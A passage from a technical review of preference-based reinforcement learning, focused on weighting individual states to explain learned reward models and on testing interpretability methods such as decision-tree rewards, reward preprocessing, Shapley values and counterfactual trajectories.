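With 100 comparisons, the penalty made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. The researchers suspect that it conflicts with the preference loss. The penalty also assumes that a step with a large weight should have a large reward, with the same sign as the return. In a weighted sum, a large weight only means that the person's answer is stronger evidence about that step, whose reward can still be positive or negative. This assumption seems safer, but the test was offline and used demonstration weights,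 so it doesn't show that Hindsight PRIOR would improve with a weighted sum.

Weighting steps by their similarity to an expert demonstration is likely to be more useful for finding what earned a preference than for finding what lost one. If a person rejects a clip because the robot dropped the box, the drop is probably the step least like the demonstration, so it gets the least weight. The steps that the robot performed well then get most of the blame for the rejection.

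The method also did well with 200 comparisons per task from experienced human annotators. It succeeded 56% of the time at closing the box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. The published results with human comparisons don't include an ordinary reward model, so they can't show how much the weights themselves added.

### Dividing a score among words

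The same arithmetic applies to language models, where a reward model usually gives a complete reply a single score. A program can divide that score among the reply's *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the language model writes one at a time. If the shares add up to the original score and there is no discounting, the best policy stays the same, and the language model gets earlier feedback on which words helped. Hindsight PRIOR's penalty doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it changes the reward model itself. The problem with signs remains, because positive weights give a false sentence in a good reply a share of the credit. The gains from regret-based training on mathematical reasoning suggest that judging a reply in parts can help, but they don't support any particular way of dividing a score.

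### Asking people what mattered

The most direct way to find out which moments earned the preference is to ask the person who gave it. *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) argues that preferences between trajectories mislead a reward model because they treat the whole preferred trajectory as good. In *POLITE* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people therefore mark *highlights*, the parts of a trajectory that they found good or bad, and the reward model learns from both the highlights and the comparison. Unlike attention weights, highlights can be positive or negative, so a person can mark a good landing and a bad stumble in the same clip.

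*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) replaces the marking with a text box. After choosing a clip, the person can type a reason. The language model GPT-4 then turns the reason into a list of features from a fixed set, and records for each one whether the person liked it and whether its value was high or low. For a robot moving among people, the features were distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. If someone writes that the robot kept well away from people, the program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where that distance was greatest and marks it as good. Training then raises the rewards in good stretches and lowers them in bad ones, with less effect on earlier steps. (With positive weights, the published formula has these signs the wrong way round, which matters to anyone who implements it.)

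In simulation, PREDILECT learned faster with 200 comparisons than the ordinary method did with 400. But the simulated explanations were very informative. On the Half-Cheetah task, they concerned forward speed, which makes up most of the benchmark's reward. Even so, 200 explanations without the comparisons produced a final score of only 635, while the two together produced 2,378.

The human study is more informative. Forty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot, and half could also explain their choices. Each group gave 400 answers about the same pairs. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. When Holk and colleagues used only the features related to safety, the robot also kept a stronger tendency to avoid people throughout training.

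Both groups answered the same number of questions, but one group also spent time writing reasons. The result therefore shows that each comparison became more useful, but not whether each minute of a person's time did. Participants gave a reason for about 61% of the choices where they had a preference, so people will often skip an optional text box.

Translating the reasons also introduced errors. Judged against a human reader, GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86% of the time and the person's attitude to them 77% of the time. About 12% of the features it reported were ones the person had not mentioned. Small differences in wording could also change which part of the clip the program marked. For example, two participants praised the robot for moving more slowly. GPT-4 recorded one comment as approval of low speed and the other as disapproval of high speed, so the program would mark the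 slowest stretch of one clip as good and the fastest stretch of the other as bad.

People can also indicate a bad moment by taking over the controls. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) considers runs in which a robot starts to go wrong, a person steps in and the task succeeds. Ordinary training passes credit for the success back along the whole run, including the stretch that made the person step in. The takeover shows roughly where that stretch ended, but not where it began. The method therefore uses a separate model of task progress to find the bad stretch, then lowers the inflated values of the actions in it.

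## Learning state importance to explain the reward

To check a reward model, someone has to choose which moments of behaviour to look at. A dataset of Hopper runs can contain a million steps, and a few picked at random will mostly show routine hopping that had little to do with anyone's preference. In *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, Zhang and Kashima (2023) weight every state to find the moments worth showing. Their method is mainly for explanation, while most methods that weight individual steps aim to reduce the number of labels needed or train better agents.

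The usual tools for explaining neural networks require the user to choose which examples to explain. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a chosen image that most affected a network's output. In recordings of an agent exploring a maze, most images may come from paths to dead ends, and a saliency map of one of those would reveal little about how the reward model recognises the goal.

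Zhang and Kashima assume that a person's preference between long clips depends on only a few states. In the Atari game BeamRider, the player's ship shoots at approaching enemies, so a frame with an enemy should matter and a frame of open space should not. Zhang and Kashima learn the importance of each state from the comparisons, whereas Verma and Metcalf take it from a world model that is not trained on preferences. Importance learned from comparisons can in principle differ between two people who want different things.

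### A weight and an unweighted reward for each state

The model has three parts:

- The *encoder* is a neural network that turns a state $s$ into a list of numbers, $f(s)$. For Atari it processes images, and for the robots it processes sensor readings.
- The *weighting network* takes that list and calculates one number, the weight $w(s)$.
- The *reward vector* $\theta$ is a list of the same length as $f(s)$, and it is the same for every state.

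Multiplying the encoded state by the reward vector gives an unweighted reward, $u(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$. The reward of a state is the weight times this number, and the predicted return of a segment is the sum:

$$\hat r(s) = w(s)\,u(s), \qquad \hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w(s_t)\,u(s_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns two returns into a probability in the usual way, and training adjusts all three parts together. Suppose a segment has three states:

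| State | Unweighted reward | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The predicted return is 1.7, nearly all of it from the first state. The agent later trains on the numbers in the last column. In Preference Transformer, by contrast, the weights affect only how the reward model learns.

A weight can be negative, so Zhang and Kashima measure importance by its absolute value. The sign has no meaning by itself, because reversing the signs of all the weights and the reward vector together leaves every reward unchanged.

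The weights also don't have to add up to one. Gao and colleagues normalise theirs within each clip, partly to keep the rewards at a consistent size, but this gives a clip in which nothing happens the same total weight as a clip full of action. Without normalisation, every weight in the uneventful clip can be close to zero, so states from different clips can be ranked against each other, as a method that selects examples from a whole dataset requires.

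Because the weighting network receives only the current state, two identical states always have the same weight, whatever happened before them. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes tasks where the reward depends on earlier states. In one, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. Zhang and Kashima's model would give the treasure zone the same weight with or without the key.

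Early and colleagues instead used a recurrent network, which passes a memory from one step to the next and bases each reward on it. They limited the memory to two numbers so that they could plot it and see what the network had stored. They trained their models on numerical scores for whole trajectories, not on comparisons.

### Two penalties

Nothing in the model so far makes the weights sparse. Zhang and Kashima therefore add two penalties to the preference loss:

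$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}.$$

For one comparison, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_s |w(s)|, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \big(w(s_t) - w(s_{t+1})\big)^2,$$

with both sums running over both clips. The program averages them over all comparisons. For the three-state segment above, the sparsity penalty is 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the smoothness penalty is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

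The sparsity penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength, $\lambda_1$, however small the weight is. The preference loss pushes a weight away from zero when the state helps to predict the answers. If the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.73, the preference loss pushes the weight of a state in that clip with a strength of 0.27 times the size of the state's unweighted reward. For the first state in the example, that strength is 0.54. If a kind of state appears equally often in chosen and rejected clips, the pushes from the preference loss roughly cancel, so the penalty shrinks its weight to zero.

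The smoothness penalty is used because important events often last several steps, as when an enemy ship approaches. A single step with a weight of 0.9 between two steps with weights of zero has a smoothness penalty of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Spreading the same total over three steps, with 0.3 each, reduces the penalty to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The sparsity penalty is 0.9 in both cases, so the two penalties together favour short blocks of important states over isolated ones.

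In early experiments with the penalties at full strength from the start, almost all the weights ended up near zero. Zhang and Kashima suggest that this happens because an untrained weighting network produces weights close to zero, and the penalties keep them there. They used 60-step clips, so each comparison of two clips involves 120 weights. If the average size of these weights is 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 12, and with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ it adds 1.2 to the loss. A model whose weights are all zero predicts 50% for every comparison and has a loss of 0.69. Until the weights start to predict the answers well, training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking them all to zero.

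They solve this by increasing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ linearly from small starting values. The model first learns to predict the answers with little restriction on the weights. As the penalties grow, they force it to drop the states that contribute least.

The final strength of each penalty was chosen from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by testing the candidates on a held-out tenth of the comparisons. This presumably favours settings that predict answers well, which may not be the ones whose weights are easiest to interpret.

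### The same rewards with different weights

The comparisons constrain only the product of a state's weight and its unweighted reward. How the model splits a reward between the two depends on the penalties, the network's design and the course of training. The explanation uses only the weights, so it also depends on these factors.

A state with a weight of 0.9 and an unweighted reward of 0 would rank near the top, but removing it from a clip would not change the predicted return. Researchers who study attention in transformers know this problem well. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) discusses how the language model BERT gives very large attention weights to the markers that separate sentences. Changing the size of those weights does not affect BERT's predictions, likely because they multiply vectors that are almost zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) gives the general rule that an item's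 effect on a weighted sum depends on its weight, the length of the vector being weighted, and whether that vector points in the same direction as the others. In Zhang and Kashima's model, the relevant direction is that of the reward vector.

The sparsity penalty can also be reduced without making any more weights zero. Multiplying the reward vector by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves all rewards and predictions unchanged, but in the three-state example it reduces the sparsity penalty from 1.0 to 0.1 and the smoothness penalty from 0.82 to 0.0082. Repeating this can make both penalties arbitrarily small.

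Rescaling every weight equally at least preserves their order. But the encoder can also rescale states individually, and then the order can change. Suppose state A has a reward of 1.8 and state B has a reward of 0.2:

| | State A | State B | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, weight × unweighted reward | 0.9 × 2 | 0.1 × 2 | 1.0 |
| Second model, weight × unweighted reward | 0.09 × 20 | 0.1 × 2 | 0.19 |

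Both models assign the same rewards, predict the same answers and would train the same agent. The first ranks A as more important and the second ranks B slightly higher, even though A contributes nine times as much to the return. There is no evidence that importance and contribution differ this much in trained models, but the objective favors the second model because its sparsity penalty is lower.

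Sparse coding, which describes each signal as a combination of a few learned patterns, would have the same loophole, because larger patterns allow smaller coefficients. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) describes the common remedy of limiting the length of each pattern to one. Zhang and Kashima's published equations don't limit the reward vector or the encoded states, but an implementation could, for example with a standard penalty on large network weights.

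Limiting only the reward vector's length would not be enough, because the encoder could produce longer vectors instead. If the reward vector and the encoder's vectors all had a maximum length of one, every unweighted reward would be between −1 and 1. A state with a small weight would then always have a small reward, which would justify leaving it out of an explanation. A state with a large weight could still have a reward of zero.

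The loophole affects how to read one reported result, because a weight of 0.1 is small only relative to the other weights and the unweighted rewards. Zhang and Kashima found that at least half of the weights on every dataset were between −0.1 and 0.1, and took this as confirmation that the sparsity penalty works. The share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the top tenth of states would be more informative, because rescaling all the weights does not change it.

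Zhang's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Human Guidance*, appears to include the same framework and presents it as an attention mechanism inside the reward function. Experiments on language tasks give reason to be careful with that comparison. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights can lead to equivalent predictions, and that learned weights often do not correlate with other measures of input importance. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) is slightly more favourable, finding that the item with the highest attention weight often affects the output more than an item with a lower one, but that its effect is small in many cases.

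Unlike most transformers, this model computes the return as a plain sum of rewards, so removing a state changes the return by exactly that state's reward. Ranking states by the absolute size of their rewards is therefore a simple alternative to the weights, and it orders states by their exact contributions to the model's prediction, given the model's choice of zero point. Zhang and Kashima tested a ranking of this kind, but as a method to compare the weights against.

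### Frames from BeamRider

They ran their experiments on 17 offline datasets. Eight came from D4RL, with a medium and an expert version for each of Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and Ant. The other nine were recordings of a deep Q-network learning to play Atari games.

For each dataset, they cut three 60-step clips from each of 250 trajectories and formed 5,000 random pairs from the 750 clips. A scripted teacher answered every pair three times, choosing at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true rewards, which gave 15,000 simulated answers per dataset. A person working at the pace of the 2017 labellers would need between 12 and 21 hours to give that many. The study therefore provides no evidence about human preferences or about learning from few comparisons. Sparsity might help when labels are scarce, since it rules out many reward functions, but the experiments did not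 vary the number of labels.

To see what the weights picked out, Zhang and Kashima took 60 clips of BeamRider, half of which the reward model had trained on. They found the state with the largest absolute weight in each clip, looked at it together with the frames just before and after, and sorted the results into categories. The percentages that they report correspond to the following counts:

| What the frames show | Clips | Judged critical |
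|---|---|---|
| The player's ship is destroyed | 15 | Yes |
| The player has fired at enemies | 10 | Yes |
| Enemies are approaching | 7 | Yes |
| An enemy is destroyed | 7 | Yes |
| Enemies and enemy missiles are both present (three categories) | 6 | Yes |
| The ship is flying through open space | 7 | No |
| The screen is flickering | 5 | No |
| The player has fired into open space | 3 | No |

The researchers judged 45 of the 60 states to be critical to the game (they report 74.8%, the sum of rounded percentages). This is encouraging, but they were judging their own method's output and did not judge random frames for comparison. Enemies are on the screen for much of a game of BeamRider, so many random frames might also count as critical. A stronger test would mix top-weighted and random frames and have people judge them without knowing which were which.

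A state can also be critical to the game without being decisive for the preference. The scripted teacher's answers depended on the game score, which does not fall when the player loses a ship. Losing one affects a clip's score only indirectly, because the player briefly can't shoot. Yet ship losses were the largest category. The reward model may have learned correctly that such clips tend to score less, but the points were not won in those frames. The recordings include the points scored at every step, so one could count how often the top-weighted states were close to a change in score. This would test the weights against the real cause of the answers, without anyone judging the frames by eye.

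The screen flickers when a ship or an enemy explodes, and in five clips the model wrongly gave its largest weight to flickering alone, a small case of causal confusion. A user who saw these frames could suspect the problem and collect comparisons between clips that flicker for different reasons. Zhang and Kashima see finding such faults as one of the main uses of their method.

They also noticed that the weights missed the start of events. When the player lost a ship, the largest weight was on a frame where the number of remaining lives had already dropped, not on the frame where the missile hit. They treat this as a weakness of the learned reward. The smoothness penalty may contribute, because it encourages the model to spread weight over neighbouring frames, which blurs the boundary of an event. It might also lead the model to put more weight on the flicker, which lasts several frames,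 than on a collision that takes only one. Training the same model with several strengths of the smoothness penalty would test this.

### Deleting important states from demonstrations

Looking at frames cannot show whether they are representative, so Zhang and Kashima also devised a numerical test. They define a state as important if an expert's demonstrations are of less use without it, and test this as follows:

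1. Rank the states in a set of expert demonstrations by importance.
2. Delete the top 10%.
3. Train an agent on the rest by behavioural cloning.
4. Measure how well the agent performs, then repeat with 20%, 30% and 40% deleted.

A better ranking should make performance fall faster. Behavioural cloning suits this test because it uses no reward function, so a change in performance must come from the missing data. The test works only with expert demonstrations, because weaker players make mistakes, and deleting those could improve the agent even if the states were important.

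Deleting states at random had hardly any effect. With 40% of the data deleted, agents for the Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah performed as well as before, and the Ant lost about 10%. Deleting the states with the largest weights reduced performance on all four tasks, and on all except the Ant it fell sharply after the first 10% of the data was deleted.

The result for the third ranking, by absolute reward, is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, deleting these states had little effect on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, and affected Hopper only after more than 20% of the data was deleted. According to the caption for the same results, this ranking did better than random deletion only on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. The conclusion that weights are a better guide than rewards depends on which version is right and how much performance fell.

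The absolute reward is the state's exact contribution to the predicted preference, apart from the choice of zero point. If the main text is right, the states that contributed most turned out to be dispensable in the test, so the test is measuring something other than what decided the preference. Zhang and Kashima suggest that states with large rewards may represent the completion of a task, while the decisions that led there came earlier. That makes sense for a maze with a goal, but less for a running robot, which has no task to complete and earns a reward for its speed at every step.

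The parts of a demonstration that a learner needs to copy an expert can be quite different from the parts that made someone prefer the expert's behaviour. *FrameSkip* (2026), a method for training robots on fewer frames from each demonstration, gives a high score to frames where the action changes abruptly. These often show the robot touching, grasping or releasing an object. The method calculates the score from the demonstrations alone, without any preferences. Deleting frames by a score of this kind would be a useful comparison. If it damaged behavioural cloning as much as deleting frames by the learned weights did, the test would provide no evidence that the weights had captured anything about preferences.

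### A fairer control than random deletion

Random deletion is also too easy to overcome, because the agent can nearly always copy a similar state instead. The Hopper barely moves in a single step, so the states just before and after a deleted one are almost identical to it. Even when the program deletes 40% of states at random, the chance that any particular ten steps in a row are all deleted is about 1 in 9,500.

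The learned weights are smooth, so the states with the largest weights come in consecutive blocks. Deleting a block removes a whole stretch of movement, including the neighboring states that could substitute for one another. A fairer control would delete random blocks of the same lengths. If that hurt the agent's performance nearly as much, most of the reported effect would come from deleting consecutive states, not from deleting important ones.

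Deleting random blocks would still differ in one way from deleting the states with large weights. The Hopper repeats the same movement thousands of times, and random blocks would fall at different points of the hop, so the agent could learn each point from other repetitions. The weighting network, however, gives similar states similar weights wherever they occur. If it happened to give large weights to the top of the hop, the program would delete the top of every hop, and the agent would have no example of what to do there. The agent would probably fall, which would end the run.

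Any smooth rule for ranking states could cause this, even one unrelated to preferences. An untrained weighting network with random parameters would be a good control, because it also groups similar states together. Ranking by absolute reward does too, at least roughly. If that ranking really had little effect, as the main text reports, then grouping similar states is not enough by itself to explain the damage, which is another reason the contradiction matters.

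The paper also has no task on which both the deletion test and the study of individual frames support the weights. The deletion test was limited to the four robots because the Atari recordings contain no expert demonstrations, and the frame study covered only BeamRider.

### What the weights cost in performance

A model that is easier to explain would be less attractive if it trained worse agents. Zhang and Kashima compared their rewards with those of the standard summed-reward model and with T-REX, which learns from rankings of whole trajectories. For each dataset, they trained agents with the same offline algorithm on all three kinds of reward. The table gives average returns and standard errors over five runs for eight of the 17 datasets:

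| Dataset | With state weights | Standard model | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.9 ± 0.7 | −19.9 ± 1.0 | −20.9 ± 0.0 |
| Boxing | 21 ± 14 | −9 ± 5 | −8 ± 3 |
| Hero | 4,398 ± 2,046 | 1,044 ± 543 | 770 ± 422 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,589 ± 127 | 1,730 ± 17 | 1,731 ± 41 |
| Hopper, expert | 3,604 ± 8 | 3,515 ± 38 | 3,578 ± 26 |
| Ant, medium | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 | 3,441 ± 169 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 5,374 ± 29 | 5,124 ± 17 | 5,247 ± 11 |
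| Half-Cheetah, expert | 11,300 ± 148 | 11,252 ± 176 | 11,493 ± 21 |

Zhang and Kashima count nine datasets on which their method beat the standard model, but their averages show ten. They leave out the expert version of Half-Cheetah, perhaps because their method had the highest average of the three methods only on the nine they list.

Most of these wins and losses could be due to chance. The gap between the weighted and standard models exceeds twice its standard error on only three datasets (Boxing, Hopper expert and Half-Cheetah medium), and by a wide margin only on Half-Cheetah. The weighted model did better on all three. It did worse on seven others, each time by less than twice the standard error, which is consistent with the claim that adding weights causes no significant loss. But five runs per dataset could easily be too few to detect a moderate loss, such as the 8% lower average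 on Hopper medium.

Equal performance also means little when the agent did not learn to play with either reward model. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −19.9 means the agent lost by about 21 to 1. On the D4RL datasets, by contrast, offline agents can sometimes do well even with a wrong reward. Without a comparison to agents trained on a reward of zero, it is hard to tell how much either reward model contributed.

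### Rewards that arrive at every step

The assumption that only a few states matter fits a game where points are rare better than a robot that earns a reward at every step. Zhang and Kashima suspect that their method does worse when the true reward is dense, and name this as something to improve. They point to larger gaps on the Seaquest, Hopper medium, Walker2d expert and Ant medium datasets.

Their results support this only weakly. All eight robot datasets have dense rewards, and the weighted model had the higher average on four of them, including the medium version of Half-Cheetah, its clearest win anywhere. On Walker2d expert, one of the four datasets they name, its average was 4,964 against 4,971, a difference of 0.15%.

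If a scripted teacher prefers one clip of steady hopping to another, every step contributes a little to that preference. Explaining it by listing only the few most important moments would misrepresent the reason, even if the model predicted the preference well.

The sparsity penalty may avoid some of this. Comparisons between equally long clips don't determine what constant is added to every reward, and the penalty favours the constant that makes as many rewards as possible zero. For the Hopper, ordinary hopping could then get a reward of zero, with large weights only for unusually fast or slow moments. Those moments would reasonably explain why one clip beat another.

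The same choice could harm the agent, though, because it gains nothing by staying upright if ordinary hopping has a reward of zero. The survival instinct of offline agents may hide this problem, but an agent that learns online would not have that instinct.

### Later work on the same problem

There seems to be little direct follow-up. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the framework briefly in their survey, where they call work on explaining rewards learned from human feedback "quite sparse". Most of that work uses decision trees as reward models. Zhang's thesis lists future directions, including choosing questions more efficiently and handling people with several competing values, but not further tests of the state weights. In another chapter, Zhang estimates how reliable each labeller is when many people give comparisons. Combining these estimates with the state weights would be a natural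 way to move from simulated answers to human ones.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the ambiguity about each step's reward that the sparsity penalty is also meant to resolve. The researchers ask people for more information instead of assuming that few steps matter. People watch two clips with the same starting point, goal and obstacles, choose one, and record their reasons. The reward model has to predict both the choice and the reasons. Each reason applies to the whole clip, so it narrows down which feature mattered but not when it mattered.

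*Know your Trajectory* (2025) returns to the problem of which behaviour to show, but for an agent that has already learned its task. It builds on an older definition of importance, the difference between the value of the best action in a state and the value of the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The researchers found that this worked best when combined with a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and they used the result to select whole trajectories instead of single states.

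The two definitions of importance can pick out different frames of the same event. Once a missile has hit the player's ship in BeamRider, no action makes any difference, so $I(s)$ is zero. A moment earlier, when the player could still have dodged, $I(s)$ is large. Zhang and Kashima's weights were largest after the hit in a quarter of their clips. Those frames help in checking what the reward model responds to, but finding where the agent went wrong would require the earlier ones.

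## Other explanations of a learned reward, and how to test them

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) trained agents on rewards learned from preferences in BeamRider, an Atari game where a ship shoots at approaching enemies. In several runs, the agent moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing.

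Why the agent stays at the edge, what its reward model values, and what the preferences were about are separate questions, and none of their answers follows from the other two. The agent stays at the edge because enemies don't hit it there. One of the reward models gave a high reward to frames where a shot was about to hit an enemy, and none to frames where it had just hit one. The researchers meant the preferences to teach the model that destroying enemies is good.

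### Policy, reward and person

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning is about the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and groups them by whether they explain a whole policy, one run or a single action.

A good policy is weak evidence that the reward behind it is right. Kalra and Brown also learned a reward for CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The scripted teacher gave a point for every step on which the pole was nearly upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. The recordings came from a random policy, and the pole usually fell long before the cart got that far, so the learned reward depended almost entirely on the pole. The table gives the agents' average scores out of 200:

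| Cart's starting position | Reward learned as a tree | Reward learned by a neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the track | 200 | 156 | 200 |
| Edge of the allowed range | 8 | 21 | 172 |

From the usual starting position, the first agent behaves perfectly, so watching it reveals nothing wrong. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*.

Even a correct reward may not explain what an agent does. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right during training. Agents rewarded for getting the coin can instead learn to run to the right.

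Knowing the reward model may not reveal what the person cared about either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included all the relevant information. No analysis of the model without food inputs could have revealed that the preferences depended on spilled food, because the model had no information about it.

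### Two rankings of the same moments

Programs that summarise a policy often rank states by the action gap, which is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. They then show short clips around the states with the largest gaps. This ranking can differ greatly from one based on the learned reward.

Suppose a reward model gives the Hopper 5 points for landing a flip upright and nothing for anything else. At take-off, a strong push leads to an upright landing and a weak push leaves the robot on its back. The run ends right after the landing, whatever the robot does. Without discounting, the numbers are:

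| Moment | Learned reward | Value of best action | Value of worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Upright landing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The take-off ranks first by action gap, but the landing ranks first by reward, so the right moment to show depends on the question being asked, as it did with the missile hit in BeamRider.

Potential shaping can reverse the ranking by reward without changing the gaps. If the landing has potential 5 and every other state has potential 0, the reward for going from take-off to landing rises from 0 to 5, and the reward for leaving the landing falls from 5 to 0. The gaps are still 5 and 0, because shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state. The ranking by reward therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent reward functions the model happened to learn.

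The action gap also has weaknesses. Any mistake in the reward model carries over to the values used to compute the gap, and a single disastrous action that the agent never takes can make a routine state look important.

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states that a policy is likely to move between, then pick states that many of the likely paths out of each group pass through. Neither step uses rewards or action values. In a maze of four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the chosen states are the doors. They report that this method helped people understand the policy, but a door in such a maze earns no reward, so it would be a poor guide to what the reward model values.

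### Rewards in the form of a tree

Another approach is to use a reward model that people can read directly. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a decision tree. Each branching point tests one number, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, and each leaf at the end of a branch has a fixed reward. The program builds the tree in three steps:

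1. Calculate a score for each trajectory that fits the comparisons as well as possible.
2. Divide each score equally among the trajectory's steps, and set each leaf's reward to the average over all the steps that fall in it.
3. Split leaves to fit the scores better, then prune the tree to balance accuracy against size.

For example, suppose two 100-step runs score 50 and 10, and spend 80 and 20 steps near the goal. The leaf for being near the goal gets a reward of (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.42, and the leaf for being far away gets 0.18. The better run raises the far leaf's reward from 0.1 to 0.18 simply because it spent 20 steps far from the goal.

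Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four small tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, or about an hour of human time. With scripted labels, the agents matched an agent trained on the true reward on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. With labels from 62 people on a fixed set of recordings, the method worked on landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed on a maze and on driving a car to a goal.

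The tree showed why the car failed. It correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point and, inside that corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings it drove straight to a goal in front of it, so the tree rewarded what usually accompanied success as well as success itself.

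Splitting on one number at a time does not work for images, because a single pixel carries little information. Kalra and Brown therefore used *differentiable* trees, where each branching point combines all the inputs into a probability of going left or right. The reward is the average of the leaves' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, so the program can train the whole tree with the usual preference loss. To make a reward traceable, the program can use only the most likely leaf.

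On a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three branching points achieved 98% of the best possible return, and the researchers could see which strokes it used to tell the digits apart. With ten digits, a deeper tree performed almost as well as a neural network (97.3% against 97.7%) but was hard to read.

The Atari results were weaker. On BeamRider, the average over the middle half of the runs was 255 for agents trained on a neural network's reward and at most 95 for those trained on a tree's reward. Using only the most likely leaf lowered the tree's result to 64.

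The trees nevertheless let Kalra and Brown see two faults before they trained an agent. In BeamRider, the screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life, which probably explains why the tree gave no reward for destroying an enemy. Zhang and Kashima's state weights also sometimes singled out flickering in this game. In Breakout, the tree rewarded bricks being gone instead of the event of hitting one.

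### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, leave the reward model as it is and look for a simpler, equivalent reward. They add potential shaping to the learned reward, which keeps the best policies the same even if the environment's rules change. They choose the potentials either to bring rewards closer to zero or to reduce how much rewards change from one step to the next.

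The choice of cost affects what a viewer sees. As an earlier section showed, shaping can turn rewards of 3, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1. The smoothness cost is lower for the second version. The simplest sparsity cost, the average absolute reward, is the same for both, but a logarithmic version is lower for the first (1.39 against 2.08 in total). Showing people both plots, as Jenner and Gleave suggest, would therefore be sensible.

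In small grid worlds, Jenner and Gleave's method removed complicated shaping they had added by hand and recovered something close to the original reward. Rewards learned from scripted comparisons in the grid worlds were still noisy, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the plots became clearly simpler but still contained noise. They think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. If so, the plots should show it.

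### Dividing a prediction among features

*Shapley values* divide a model's output among the features of a single state. Let $v(C)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The share of feature $i$ is the average change in the output from revealing the value of that feature, over every order in which the features can be revealed. The shares of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this state and its average output.

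The Hopper's eleven features have 2,048 subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids calculating $v(C)$ for every subset by training two networks. One takes states with some features hidden and learns to estimate $v(C)$, and the other learns to predict all the features' shares at once. The paper uses these networks to explain an agent's actions, its expected return and its predictions of that return. The same method would work for a learned reward.

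However, this definition can give credit to a feature that the reward model doesn't use. Suppose a model gives a reward of 4 when the Hopper spins fast and 0 otherwise, whatever its height. In the recordings, the robot spins fast half the time, and it is high up exactly when it spins fast. For a fast, high state, the average output is 2 if neither feature is known and 4 if either or both are known, so spin and height each get a share of 1. This could mislead someone checking whether the model relies on the wrong feature, because the explanation reflects the correlation in the data.

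### Changing the behaviour and scoring it again

One can break such a correlation by changing a single feature and checking how the predicted reward changes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) pairs a trajectory with an altered version. For example, if a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for a version where it swerves towards the other lane, a person can guess that the model penalises swerving. More altered versions could then show whether the reward drops because of the swerve itself or because the car gets closer to the other lane.

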